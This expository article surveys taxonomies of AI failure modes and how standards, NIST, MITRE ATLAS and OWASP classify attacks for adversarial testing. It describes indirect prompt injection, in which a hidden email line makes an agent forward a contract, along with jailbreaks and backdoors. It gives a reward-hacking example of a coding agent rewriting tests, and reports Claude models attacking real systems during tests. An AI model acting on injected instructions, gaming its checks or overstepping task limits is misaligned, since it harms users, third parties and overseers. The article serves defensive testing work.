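# Failure-Mode Taxonomies for AI Systems and Adversarial Test Coverage in Standards

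## AI systems, attacks and the role of standards

A failure-mode taxonomy for AI defines categories for the ways an AI system can fail, or an attacker can make it fail, and gives rules for deciding which category a case belongs to. Security teams use such taxonomies to plan tests and sort incidents. Standards writers need them because an instruction to "test the system against attacks" means little until someone specifies the attacks, their routes and their targets.

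Suppose a company gives its staff an AI office assistant that can read mail, open documents and send messages. An employee asks it to summarize the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward a certain contract to an outside address. The assistant forwards the contract without the employee noticing, then writes a good summary of the other messages.

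The example is invented, but real systems have come close to it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending one crafted email, without the user clicking anything. *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025) reported that Microsoft had mitigated the flaw by June 2025.

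This one email illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The assistant is an *agent* because it uses tools to carry out tasks, whereas a plain chatbot only produces answers. The hidden instruction's *input modality* is text, though it could have been hidden in an image or a voice message. Its *channel* is email; the same sentence on a web page would have the same modality but a different channel. The *action type* is forwarding a file. These properties have separate names because each can vary independently. A tester who has checked whether text in emails can make an agent forward files still knows little about whether text on web pages can make it send payments.

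The attacker's method is *prompt injection*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines in the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in something the system will read, as here. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attributes the weakness to the way developers build agents, generally combining their instructions and the task data into one model input without clearly separating the two.

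A *jailbreak* is a different kind of attack, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. The user is the adversary and tries to get the model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, whereas in the office case the user is the victim. Jailbreak attempts enter through the chat box, so a test programme that consists only of them does not test the email channel.

### How testers measure attacks

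Testers look for such weaknesses in two main ways. One is *red teaming*, in which people or programs play the adversary and search for failures. The other is running a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can rerun on another system. AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates four settings (office work, travel, Slack and banking). Each scenario pairs a legitimate request with a malicious task planted in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

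Either way, the usual result is an *attack success rate*, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, which resembles the office case, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message gets the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

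These figures look low, but they depend heavily on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and ask for a verdict only when it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes are about 3% of all attempts but about 13% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging.

Other testing choices change the measured attack success rate further. CAISI's experiments from January 2025 used the same agent throughout, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are out of date, but the way they shifted is still instructive. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that a red team developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. On a separate set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts.

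Success rates also vary by attack channel. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, email attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time depending on the model, while attacks through a group chat worked against every model tested. The judging procedure affects the rates too. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) scored 14,560 runs with two separate procedures, which gave similar rates for full successes (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates once partial compliance was counted too (7.6% and 12.6%). A buyer or regulator therefore learns rather little from a 5% attack success rate reported on its own.

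Fixed benchmarks also become outdated, because models become robust to known attacks while adversaries move on to others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives this as a reason for holding such competitions. Benchmarks remain attractive because they need few resources. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft NIST guide in January 2026, recommends them especially where time, expertise or money is short, but says they cannot meet every objective. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both red teaming and the evaluation of agents from its scope, although the office email calls for both.

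### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets down, by consensus, rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. This roughly follows the definition in Part 2 of the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2021), which sets the rules for drafting publications of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

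In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet without deviation to claim conformance, while "should" marks a recommendation, which it can ignore and still claim conformance. A developer who never tests for indirect prompt injection therefore violates a standard that requires such testing, but can still conform to one that only recommends it.

Under the ISO/IEC rules, a requirement, expressed with "shall", must be objectively verifiable, which excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Drafters may specify a product's reliability or lifetime only if a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. The rules give the example of a table, for which "four wooden legs" is a design requirement. Where possible, drafters should instead specify the stability and strength the table must show under test.

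In AI security, the requirement "The developer shall test adequately against attacks" is as vague as "sufficiently strong". An auditor can't verify "The system shall resist prompt injection" either, because no test of reasonable length could establish it. An auditor can verify the narrower claim that the developer ran a named set of attacks, through named channels, a stated number of times, and got a certain result, but someone has to name those attacks and channels first.

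ISO and IEC also publish documents with less authority than a full standard. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but committees use it when they lack the consensus for a full standard or when the technology is still developing. A Technical Report cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so nobody can be in breach of a list of attacks in one. Even a full standard becomes binding only through a law or contract that refers to it.

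AI testing involves four kinds of document, and each depends on the others:

- **A terminology document** fixes what the words mean. In the 2019 draft of NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, the stated purpose was to give later standards a common language.
- **A testing standard** sets out how to choose and run tests. ISO/IEC (2025), in the Technical Specification TS 42119-2, adapt an existing series on software testing to AI and have testers choose their techniques according to the risks of the system.
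- **A management standard** concerns the organisation and not the product. ISO/IEC (2021), in Part 1 of the *Directives*, define a management system as the connected elements by which an organisation sets policies and objectives and the processes to achieve them. An auditor of such a system checks that somebody is responsible for testing and that records exist.
- **A law** creates the duty. By the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the EU's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

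The EU links standards to law through *harmonised standards*. Once the Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. Ingenieros.es reported that the European Commission announced this step on 19 October 2026 for EN 18286, a quality management standard for high-risk AI (*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Separate standards organisations draft these texts, which gives them considerable influence over what the law means in practice. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about that work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

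If the standard terminology omits an attack, testers, auditors and regulators can all miss it. For example, if the agreed list of attacks has no entry for instructions hidden in an email, a tester who works from the list may never try one. The auditor of the management system then finds a complete file, and the regulator receives a declaration of conformity, even though hidden instructions can make the assistant forward contracts to strangers.

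### Why a list of failures replaces the usual yardstick

Testers of ordinary software can measure their tests against the code and the written specification. A tool can count the lines and branches that the tests executed and report coverage of, say, 80%. The specification states what the program must do, which gives each test an expected result. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, give the example of an online checkout, where a customer adds an item and pays, and the order then either exists or does not.

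Neither measure works for a language model. The program that runs the model performs much the same arithmetic for a polite question as for an attack, so a tester can execute nearly every line with a single prompt and learn nothing. The difference between a good answer and a disastrous one lies in the model's weights, which are numbers produced by training rather than written from a specification. Badagi and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks note that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, small changes of wording can change the result, and components that pass their own tests can fail in combination. The input is also open-ended, since any text that a stranger can put in an email is a possible test case.

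Testers count failures in AI systems, but Badagi and colleagues argue that without a taxonomy, engineers write tests for whatever failures they think of, and their employer cannot tell which risks remain. Their list sorts fifteen failure modes into five groups that call for different tests. Testers catch made-up facts by comparing answers with the source documents. Testing for prompt injection requires hostile inputs, and erratic behaviour shows up only over repeated runs.

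Measuring coverage against a list of failures is a sensible way to organise work, but it is weaker than measuring coverage of a program's code. The number of lines in a program is the same whoever tests it, whereas a list of failures includes only those its writers thought of, so a developer can score 100% on a short one. Badagi and colleagues accept that nobody can list all of a model's failures in advance, and recommend red teaming and open-ended exploration alongside the list.

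### Where the lists came from

Engineers were listing failures long before anyone did so for AI. *Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, goes back to US military procedures of the late 1940s and later spread to spaceflight and car making. For each part of a design, a team writes down the ways the part can fail (a valve can stick open, stick closed or leak), the likely cause, and the effect on the whole machine. In a common version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. The team uses the product, which falls between 1 and 1,000, to help decide what to fix first.

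FMEA is thorough because the team can work through a drawing that shows every part, such as each valve. A language model has no comparable drawing, so people who wanted a list of machine learning failures had to start from published attacks and observed accidents.

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) counted more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks published in two years, too many for engineers to follow, let alone lawyers and policymakers. The group, from Microsoft and Harvard, listed 11 intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and 6 unintentional ones, which occur without an adversary. The intentional failures include contamination of a system's training data, and the unintentional ones include a system's inability to cope when conditions differ from those of its tests. "Incomplete testing" is also one of the six unintentional failures,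 so a gap in the tests counts as a failure mode.

For each attack they also recorded whether the attacker violates access or authorisation in the traditional sense, and in seven of the eleven the attacker does not. Access controls cannot distinguish a customer from someone who copies a model by sending it carefully chosen questions. The office email is similar, since anyone may send an email. The absence of a violation is a large part of why conventional security testing tends to miss such attacks. Microsoft changed its development process based on the list. Its engineers received a threat model to work through before they deploy a machine-learning system, and its incident responders received a standard way to classify vulnerabilities.

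In 2020 Microsoft, the US non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations produced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's later *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the matrix evolved into MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATLAS arranges attack techniques by stage of attack, from reconnaissance to final damage, as MITRE's older catalogue does for ordinary computer intrusions. The matrix dealt with security failures, so the accidental failures in the 2019 list had no obvious place in it.

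The 17 entries from 2019 do not include prompt injection. The closest is "reprogramming", in which an attacker's own query makes a system perform a task its makers never intended. That definition does not cover an attack that reaches an innocent user's system through a stranger's email. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected such gaps and called their list a living document. Both ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy now include prompt injection.

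## What counts as a failure mode and how taxonomies sort them

The 2019 list from Microsoft and Harvard counts contamination of training data as a failure. Strictly speaking, contamination is an attack, and the failure comes later, when the system gives wrong answers because of what it learned. Conflating the two does little harm in a document meant to introduce engineers to new dangers, but it is a bigger problem in a test standard, because a tester who counts attacks and another who counts failures can run identical tests and report different coverage.

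A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system departs from what it should do, regardless of its cause or the harm that follows. When the office assistant from the previous section forwarded the contract, the failure mode was sending a confidential file to someone its user had not chosen. The stranger, the hidden line and the damage to the company are not part of the failure mode, and each has a separate term.

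| Notion | Meaning | Label in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The way the system departs from what it should do | The assistant sends a contract to a recipient the user did not choose |
| Attack technique | The method the adversary uses | Indirect prompt injection |
| Weakness | The property of the system that makes the failure possible | The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from text in a message |
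| Root cause | The decision or omission behind the weakness | The developers joined instructions and mail into one input |
| Harm | The damage that results | A competitor learns the terms of the contract |

The failure, the attack technique and the harm can vary independently. An assistant told to send a contract to Anna in accounts may pick an Anna at another firm, so the contract goes to the wrong person without any attack. An injected email can cause that failure too, but in one red-teaming competition it caused a different one, getting agents to leave a deadline out of a summary. If the contract is sent to an address that does not exist, the message bounces and the failure does no harm.

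Fixes are just as specific. Developers can prevent this failure by requiring approval before the assistant sends anything outside the company. But the model still follows hidden instructions, so another attacker can use them to falsify the summary.

The word "should" in the definition depends on whose expectations apply, so testers have to settle that before they can count failures. In the email case, the standard is the user's request, since she asked only for a summary. In a jailbreak, the user gets exactly what he asked for, and the answer is a failure only by the developer's rules. A shopping assistant that steers customers to the most expensive product may meet the shop's expectations but not the customer's.

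"Distinct" is harder to define because failures have no natural unit. Sending a file to the wrong person by email and doing so by chat could count as one failure mode or two. A workable rule is to split a failure mode wherever a system could pass a test for one part and still fail a test for the other. Badagi and colleagues similarly group failures by the tests each one requires.

Another difficulty, familiar to engineers who practise FMEA, is that a failure in one part often causes a failure in the larger whole. In the email case, the model fails by following instructions in text that it should have treated as data. For the assistant built around that model, following those instructions is a cause and the forwarding is the failure. For the company, the forwarding is a cause and losing control of a confidential document is the failure. All three descriptions are correct, but a taxonomy has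 to choose one level. Otherwise, people who test bare models and people who test finished products will use the same word for different events.

### The properties that taxonomies sort by

Most taxonomies in AI security classify attacks and sort them by some property of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST report AI 100-2, uses five axes: the type of AI system under attack, the stage of the life cycle, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The type of system is either predictive, such as a spam filter, or generative, such as a chatbot or an agent.

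The *life-cycle stage* is either training or deployment. An attacker who poisons training data must act before or during training, whereas the stranger in the email case needs only a deployed assistant that reads its mail. A backdoor attack spans both stages. The adversary plants a pattern in the training data, and the finished model misbehaves when the adversary later includes that pattern in an input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors in predictive systems as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

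*Knowledge* ranges from white-box attacks, in which the adversary knows everything about the model, to black-box attacks, such as the stranger's email, in which the adversary knows little or nothing and uses the system through its normal interfaces. In grey-box attacks, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but testers use them to test how well a system withstands the worst possible adversary.

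*Capabilities* are what the adversary controls. For predictive systems, the report lists six, including control of the training data, control of the model and the ability to submit queries. For generative systems, control of outside material that the model will read also matters, and the stranger needed only this capability.

*Goals* follow the traditional division of computer security. In NIST's terms, an attacker may seek an availability breakdown (making the system unavailable to others), an integrity violation (making it misperform in a way that suits the attacker) or a privacy compromise (extracting restricted information). For generative AI, the report adds misuse enablement, which includes jailbreaks and other attempts to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

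Other taxonomies sort by technique (how the attack works), by failure (what the system does wrong) or by harm (who or what suffers). These categories are more useful than the attacker's goal after an incident, because an investigator can see that a contract was sent outside the company but may never learn why the attacker wanted it. A tester can still sort by goal, since she chooses the attacker's goal before the test begins.

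### The email under four schemes

**NIST AI 100-2.** The index of the March 2025 report sorts attacks first by type of system and then by goal. The email can be classified as an attack on generative AI, then as a privacy compromise, and within that as an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). But indirect prompt injection also appears under availability and integrity. Forwarding a contract to a stranger could also count as an integrity violation, which includes any interference that makes a system misperform to suit the attacker. The email also seems to fit another entry under privacy, "compromising connected resources".

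The generative half of the index has 20 entries but only 13 different identifiers, and ordinary prompt injection appears four times. In June 2025, NIST noted an error in one page of the index on the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, so the exact count may change. According to the report, entries repeat because attackers can use one technique for several goals. The fifth heading, "supply chain attacks", differs from the others because it names a route into the system rather than an attacker's goal.

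NIST published a draft replacement, SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft keeps the old hierarchy of methods, life-cycle stages and attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the email is still a black-box privacy attack on a deployed system. But the emphasis has changed. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, and the draft adds a separate index for them.

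**MITRE ATLAS.** *ATLAS* (2026) sorts attack methods, called *techniques*, by the attacker's aim at each step. Release 2026.07 has 16 such aims, called *tactics*, including reconnaissance, initial access, avoiding detection and stealing data. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. The other two are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

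Under ATLAS the email gets three labels, because ATLAS classifies the steps of an attack rather than whole incidents. Hiding the line from human readers is "LLM Prompt Obfuscation", which includes making text the same colour as its background. The hidden instruction itself is an indirect prompt injection, for which Cohesity, a data-security company, gives the identifier AML.T0051.001. The forwarding matches MITRE's "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out through a legitimate tool, such as email. ATLAS case studies list the techniques of an attack in sequence, so a defender can look for the step that is easiest to block.

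MITRE also tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to and its maturity ("feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized"). A tester can use these tags to find, for example, techniques that apply to agents and that attackers have already used.

The ATLAS catalogue grows quickly. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counted about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work with industry, and a move to monthly releases. The tactics, which form the catalogue's columns, can also change. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release of ATT&CK split "Defense Evasion" into two tactics, one for stealth and one for impairing defences, but ATLAS 2026.07 still has the single tactic. A claim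 to have tested "all ATLAS techniques" is therefore hard to interpret without a release number.

**The OWASP Top 10.** OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its list of the most serious security risks to web applications. In August, OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its equivalent list for applications built on language models. Its ten entries are of several kinds. Prompt injection and data and model poisoning are techniques. Sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and hidden context exposure are failures. Excessive agency, where developers give a model more power than its task needs, is a weakness, as are improper output handling and the weaknesses of vectors and embeddings (the numerical indexes that systems use to look up documents). Supply chain is a route by which problems reach a system, and unbounded consumption, where someone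 runs up a very large computing bill, is closest to a harm.

The email fits the top three entries equally well. The attacker used prompt injection, the assistant disclosed sensitive information, and its permission to send files to anyone made the disclosure possible. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security-testing company Invicti, explains that the list covers models used as components of an application. A separate OWASP list covers models that act, so an office assistant that reads mail and sends files needs both lists.

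| Scheme | Main axis | Label for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) | Attacker's goal, within type of system | Privacy compromise by indirect prompt injection |
| Hamin (draft SP 2400-102) | The same hierarchy, with more attention to agents | The same on those axes |
| MITRE (ATLAS 2026.07) | Attacker's aim at each step, then technique | Obfuscation, then indirect injection, then exfiltration through a tool |
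| OWASP (Top 10, 2026) | None; a ranked list of risks | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |

OWASP's ranking shows how overlap can affect the numbers. For the first time, its contributors checked their vote against public incident records. By Invicti's account, they collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and weighted the vote at three-quarters and the incidents at one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the top on incidents, despite placing near the bottom in the vote.

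OWASP attributes the first gap to a "defense effect", in which security teams fight prompt injection so hard that fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but overlap between the categories could produce the same pattern. One person might file the office email by its result, as a disclosure, while another files it by its method, as an injection. Vulnerability databases describe flaws in products, so their entries may tend towards the result or the weakness. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers use the technique, and a poor reason to cut the number of injection tests.

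### Lists, hierarchies and facets

The four schemes differ in structure as well as in their axes. The OWASP Top 10 is a *flat list*, with no levels or stated relations between entries. It is short enough to remember, which is much of its value to a busy developer. The NIST index is a *hierarchy*, in which each heading divides into narrower ones. Whoever designs a hierarchy has to choose which axis comes first and repeat any lower-level category that belongs under several upper headings. A *faceted scheme* gives each case one value on each of several separate axes, as when a shop lets customers filter shoes by size, colour and price. ATLAS is partly faceted, because its tags for maturity and type of system are independent of its columns.

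People who build taxonomies usually want the categories on an axis to be *exclusive*, so that no case belongs to more than one, and *exhaustive*, so that every case belongs to at least one. If both conditions hold, every case belongs to exactly one category, and the percentages of cases in each category add up to 100.

Neither mutual exclusivity nor exhaustiveness is easy to achieve, even on a simple axis. The two life-cycle stages look exclusive, but a backdoor attack requires both, so the scheme needs a third category for attacks that span them. Adding an "other" category makes the scheme exhaustive, but if half the cases fall into it, the scheme has classified very little.

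When a single list draws its categories from several axes, the categories are certain to overlap. If the four NIST goals for generative AI, three life-cycle stages (training, deployment and both) and three levels of knowledge are each exclusive and exhaustive sets, every attack has exactly one goal, one stage and one level of knowledge. A single list of all ten categories therefore includes every attack three times. In general, a list that pools the categories of *k* such axes includes every case *k* times.

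If the same axes are kept separate, they give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells, and each attack belongs to one of them. The email is in the cell "privacy, deployment, black-box". After a single test with that email, a tester could tick three of the ten pooled categories and report 30% coverage, or tick one of the 36 cells and report just under 3%. The second figure is more accurate, since she has tried one combination out of 36. A drawback of facets is that every additional axis multiplies the number of cells, and some of the resulting combinations make no sense.

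### Two schemes that keep the axes apart

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, object to the repetition in the NIST index. Model poisoning has three identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective. In their view, the entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks with different objectives. They fear that such overlaps make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners.

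Their alternative lists eleven attacks and eleven impacts on the system, with a chart linking the two. They took the attacks and impacts from existing frameworks and recent papers, located each attack on a diagram of a typical AI system, grouped the similar ones and then drew the links. Six NIST entries become a single attack, "prompt injection", which the chart links to six of the eleven impacts, from leaked data to a compromised system. The office email gets the label "prompt injection" from the first list and "leakage of internal data" from the second.

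Separating attacks from impacts also helps with the confusion between "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". Kiribuchi and colleagues keep "prompt injection" because it names the mechanism, and treat bypassing safeguards as one of its impacts. A jailbreak is then a combination of an attack and an impact, so it doesn't have to be assigned to just one of the two lists.

The Japanese guide's criticism of NIST is fair, but the repetition is useful. A privacy officer can find the attacks that threaten privacy under one heading in the NIST index, whereas the Japanese guide needs a reverse look-up table for this. The guide also mixes naming schemes in its own list of attacks. "Prompt stealing" and "training data-related information gathering" are named after what the attacker gets, while "Rowhammer" is named after a way of corrupting memory chips. The guide says it keeps some established terms that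 describe the method poorly because readers already know them.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, separate failures from attack strategies. The group, which includes researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and eBay, built a system that uses AI to help people test shopping assistants. The system uses eight failure types, such as hallucination, bias and ignoring a customer's stated budget, and twelve attack strategies, such as claiming a professional credential or presenting a dangerous activity as routine. Each suggested probe has labels for its strategy and for the failure it is meant to expose.

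With both labels, reviewers can see what a single list would not show, such as which strategies expose hallucinations and how many attempts succeeded or failed. In an experiment with 71 auditors, AI assistance raised the average rate of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2% and widened the range of attacks that individuals tried. The experiment did not compare two labels with one, so the gain is evidence for the assistance as a whole but is little evidence about the taxonomy itself.

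Even when a taxonomy uses separate axes, categories on the same axis can overlap. Park and colleagues define a "safety" failure as a recommendation that risks physical or financial harm, and a "hallucination" as a fabricated claim. An assistant that invents a medical benefit for a herbal supplement commits both. The categories overlap because one refers to the possible harm and the other to what the system did wrong. The OWASP list has the same problem on a larger scale. Park and colleagues' scheme could separate the two by recording severity or type of harm as a third facet.

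One group of their strategies, called "Measurement, not manipulation", involves no trickery. In one, the tester sends two requests that differ only in a stated characteristic of the customer, such as age, and compares the answers. If the assistant treats the two customers differently without good reason, it has failed, even though nobody deceived or pressured it.

### Failures with no attacker

*Reward hacking* is a failure without an adversary. The system does well on the measure its trainers or users chose but does not do what they wanted. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program so that its tests pass, and the agent rewrites the tests. The failure mode is that the agent changed the tests and left the fault in place. The weakness is that it could edit the tests, and the cause is the gap between what the programmer measured and what she wanted. The harm comes later, if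 someone uses the broken program. The definition of a failure mode applies unchanged, even though there is no attack technique to record.

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed reward hacking as one of six unintentional failures. Attack taxonomies have no obvious place for it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, and ATLAS defines every tactic as something an adversary is trying to do.

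Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026 are harder to classify. In these cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

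A taxonomy based on root cause could classify these incidents as "misconfigured test environment" without recording what the models did. Sorting by failure mode would record both that the test environment failed to contain the models and that the models kept attacking despite signs that the targets were real. Better network settings can fix only the first problem. Classifying the incidents by attacker doesn't help either, because nobody had attacked Claude. The testers had asked it to play the attacker, and the organisations it attacked were real.

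US agencies have since distinguished failures caused by an adversary from those that are not. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise limits its operator has explicitly or implicitly set, either on its task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. Under a footnote, actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, so neither can be the primary cause of a control incident.

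The office email did not cause a control incident under this definition, because a stranger directed the assistant to forward the contract. It would have been a control incident if the assistant had sent the same file to the same address unprompted and the breach had been significant enough. The agencies compare a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, with a "cybersecurity incident", where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative.

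On balance, the definition seems to include the Claude incidents. The operators had told the models to attack, but that instruction concerned a simulation, and the definition includes implicit limits on the scope of a task. The agencies also list the exploitation of "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as a possible form of control incident. A company that preferred not to report these cases could still argue that the actions were instructed.

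The distinction between attacks and control incidents helps an investigator decide what to repair, since retraining the model will not stop strangers from sending email. It is harder to apply in the first hours after an incident, when the logs may show only that the assistant sent a file. Whether that counts as a control incident depends on whether someone later finds a hidden instruction in one of the messages. Some incidents may involve both. An injected instruction might tell an agent to forward a file, and the agent might then switch off its own monitoring without being told to. An investigator could reasonably record this as an attack followed by a control incident.

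### Whether adversarial testing should cover them

One view is that adversarial testing should exclude failures that occur without an attacker. An adversarial test needs an adversary with a goal, and an attack succeeds when it achieves that goal. When an agent rewrites its own tests, there is no attacker whose attempts a tester could count, so an attack success rate has no meaning. The tester needs to know how often the agent does this in ordinary work, which requires a representative sample of tasks rather than a search for the worst possible input. People who are good at one kind of testing may not be good at the other. Including every failure that occurs without an attacker would also make adversarial testing another name for quality control, and a standard that required it would be vague again.

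The opposite answer starts from the consequences. The company loses the contract's secrecy whether a stranger or a muddled address book caused the leak, and the same safeguard, a confirmation before anything leaves the company, could prevent both. Testers can also use adversarial methods to look for failures that involve no attacker. They can leave the tests editable and see whether the coding agent changes them, or send paired requests as Park and colleagues do. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude attacks from their definition of a control incident, but they still advise developers to red-team the controls meant to prevent such incidents. They also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently, which in effect means designing the controls as though the agent were the adversary.

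The second answer is stronger for agents, because the Claude incidents show that a model can do what an attacker would do to real systems without anyone intending it. The objection about measurement still holds, but it justifies reporting the results separately, not leaving the failures out. A faceted scheme makes this easy because it can record whether an adversary is present separately from the failure mode. The forwarded contract would then be a single failure mode with at least two tests, one with a hidden instruction in the email and one with two Annas in the address book.

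## Classifying attacks by input modality

An assistant that ignores a malicious instruction in plain text may follow the same instruction in a picture or a voice message. NIST's 2025 report lists the types of data that researchers have attacked, but its taxonomy for predictive systems does not classify attacks by data type. An attack that makes a model misinterpret a photograph gets the same label as one that makes it misinterpret a recording. That suits a reference work, but a tester who wants to know which types of input she has tried needs a separate axis for modality.

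### What belongs in each category

NIST lists images, text, audio, video and cybersecurity data, and the previous edition (NIST, 2024) also listed tabular data. These categories overlap. According to a footnote, cybersecurity data may combine several modalities, so that category describes a field of work more than a form of input. The image category includes lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and infrared. A carmaker would probably separate these sensor data from photographs, because an attacker needs different equipment to interfere with them.

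The working definitions below all use one property, the form in which input first reaches the system.

| Category | What it includes | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters that arrive as characters, including program code and tables | A screenshot of a message is an image, even if it contains only words |
| Image | Photographs, scans, drawings and screenshots | Some systems extract the words from a scan and discard the picture |
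| Audio | Speech, music and other sound | Some systems transcribe speech before the model receives it |
| Video | Moving pictures, with or without sound | Some systems look at only a few frames |
| Document | Files that can combine text, pictures and layout, such as PDFs | The model may receive the characters, a picture of each page, or both |
| Sensor data | Readings from instruments other than cameras and microphones | NIST counts lidar and radar as images |

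Documents and videos are containers for other modalities. If one assistant extracts the text from a PDF and another converts each page to an image, the same malicious file is a text attack on the first model and an image attack on the second. A tester should therefore record both the form that reached the system and the form that reached the model, as in "PDF, converted to page images".

### Modality, channel and technique

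Suppose an attacker emails a photograph of an invoice with a line printed at the bottom telling an AI assistant to approve payment. The modality is image, the channel is email and the technique is indirect prompt injection. Typing the line into the body of the email instead would change only the modality. Putting the photograph on a web page that the assistant will visit would change only the channel. Removing the line and altering the pixels so that the assistant misreads the total would change the technique.

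Lists of attack routes often mix these properties. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) lists interfaces that an attacker can use without breaking into anything, including prompts, documents, tickets, web pages, images, audio streams, sensor readings and training examples. The list is a good reminder of how many ways in there are, but it works badly as a set of test categories because an image on a web page belongs to two of them.

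Models also confuse modality and channel. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that take in sound and video, found that models tended to mistake background speech in a video for new instructions from the user, and then forgot the original request. An attacker could exploit this confusion by speaking near the camera, though the benchmark itself involved no attack. A tester who only plays malicious requests as the user's speech would miss this weakness, but could still truthfully report having tested audio.

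### A printed instruction and a pixel change

The two doctored invoices are the hardest case for classification by modality, because both arrive as emailed images and may serve the same fraud, but they work differently. The printed line works because the model follows the words as an instruction, as it might in plain text. The pixel change contains no words. The attacker calculates, often on a substitute model, which small changes push the output towards a wrong answer. Images suit this method because, as NIST notes, their values are continuous and an attacker can apply the calculation directly. Text is made of discrete characters, which can't be changed by small amounts, although some strings that are meaningless to a reader have a similar effect on language models.

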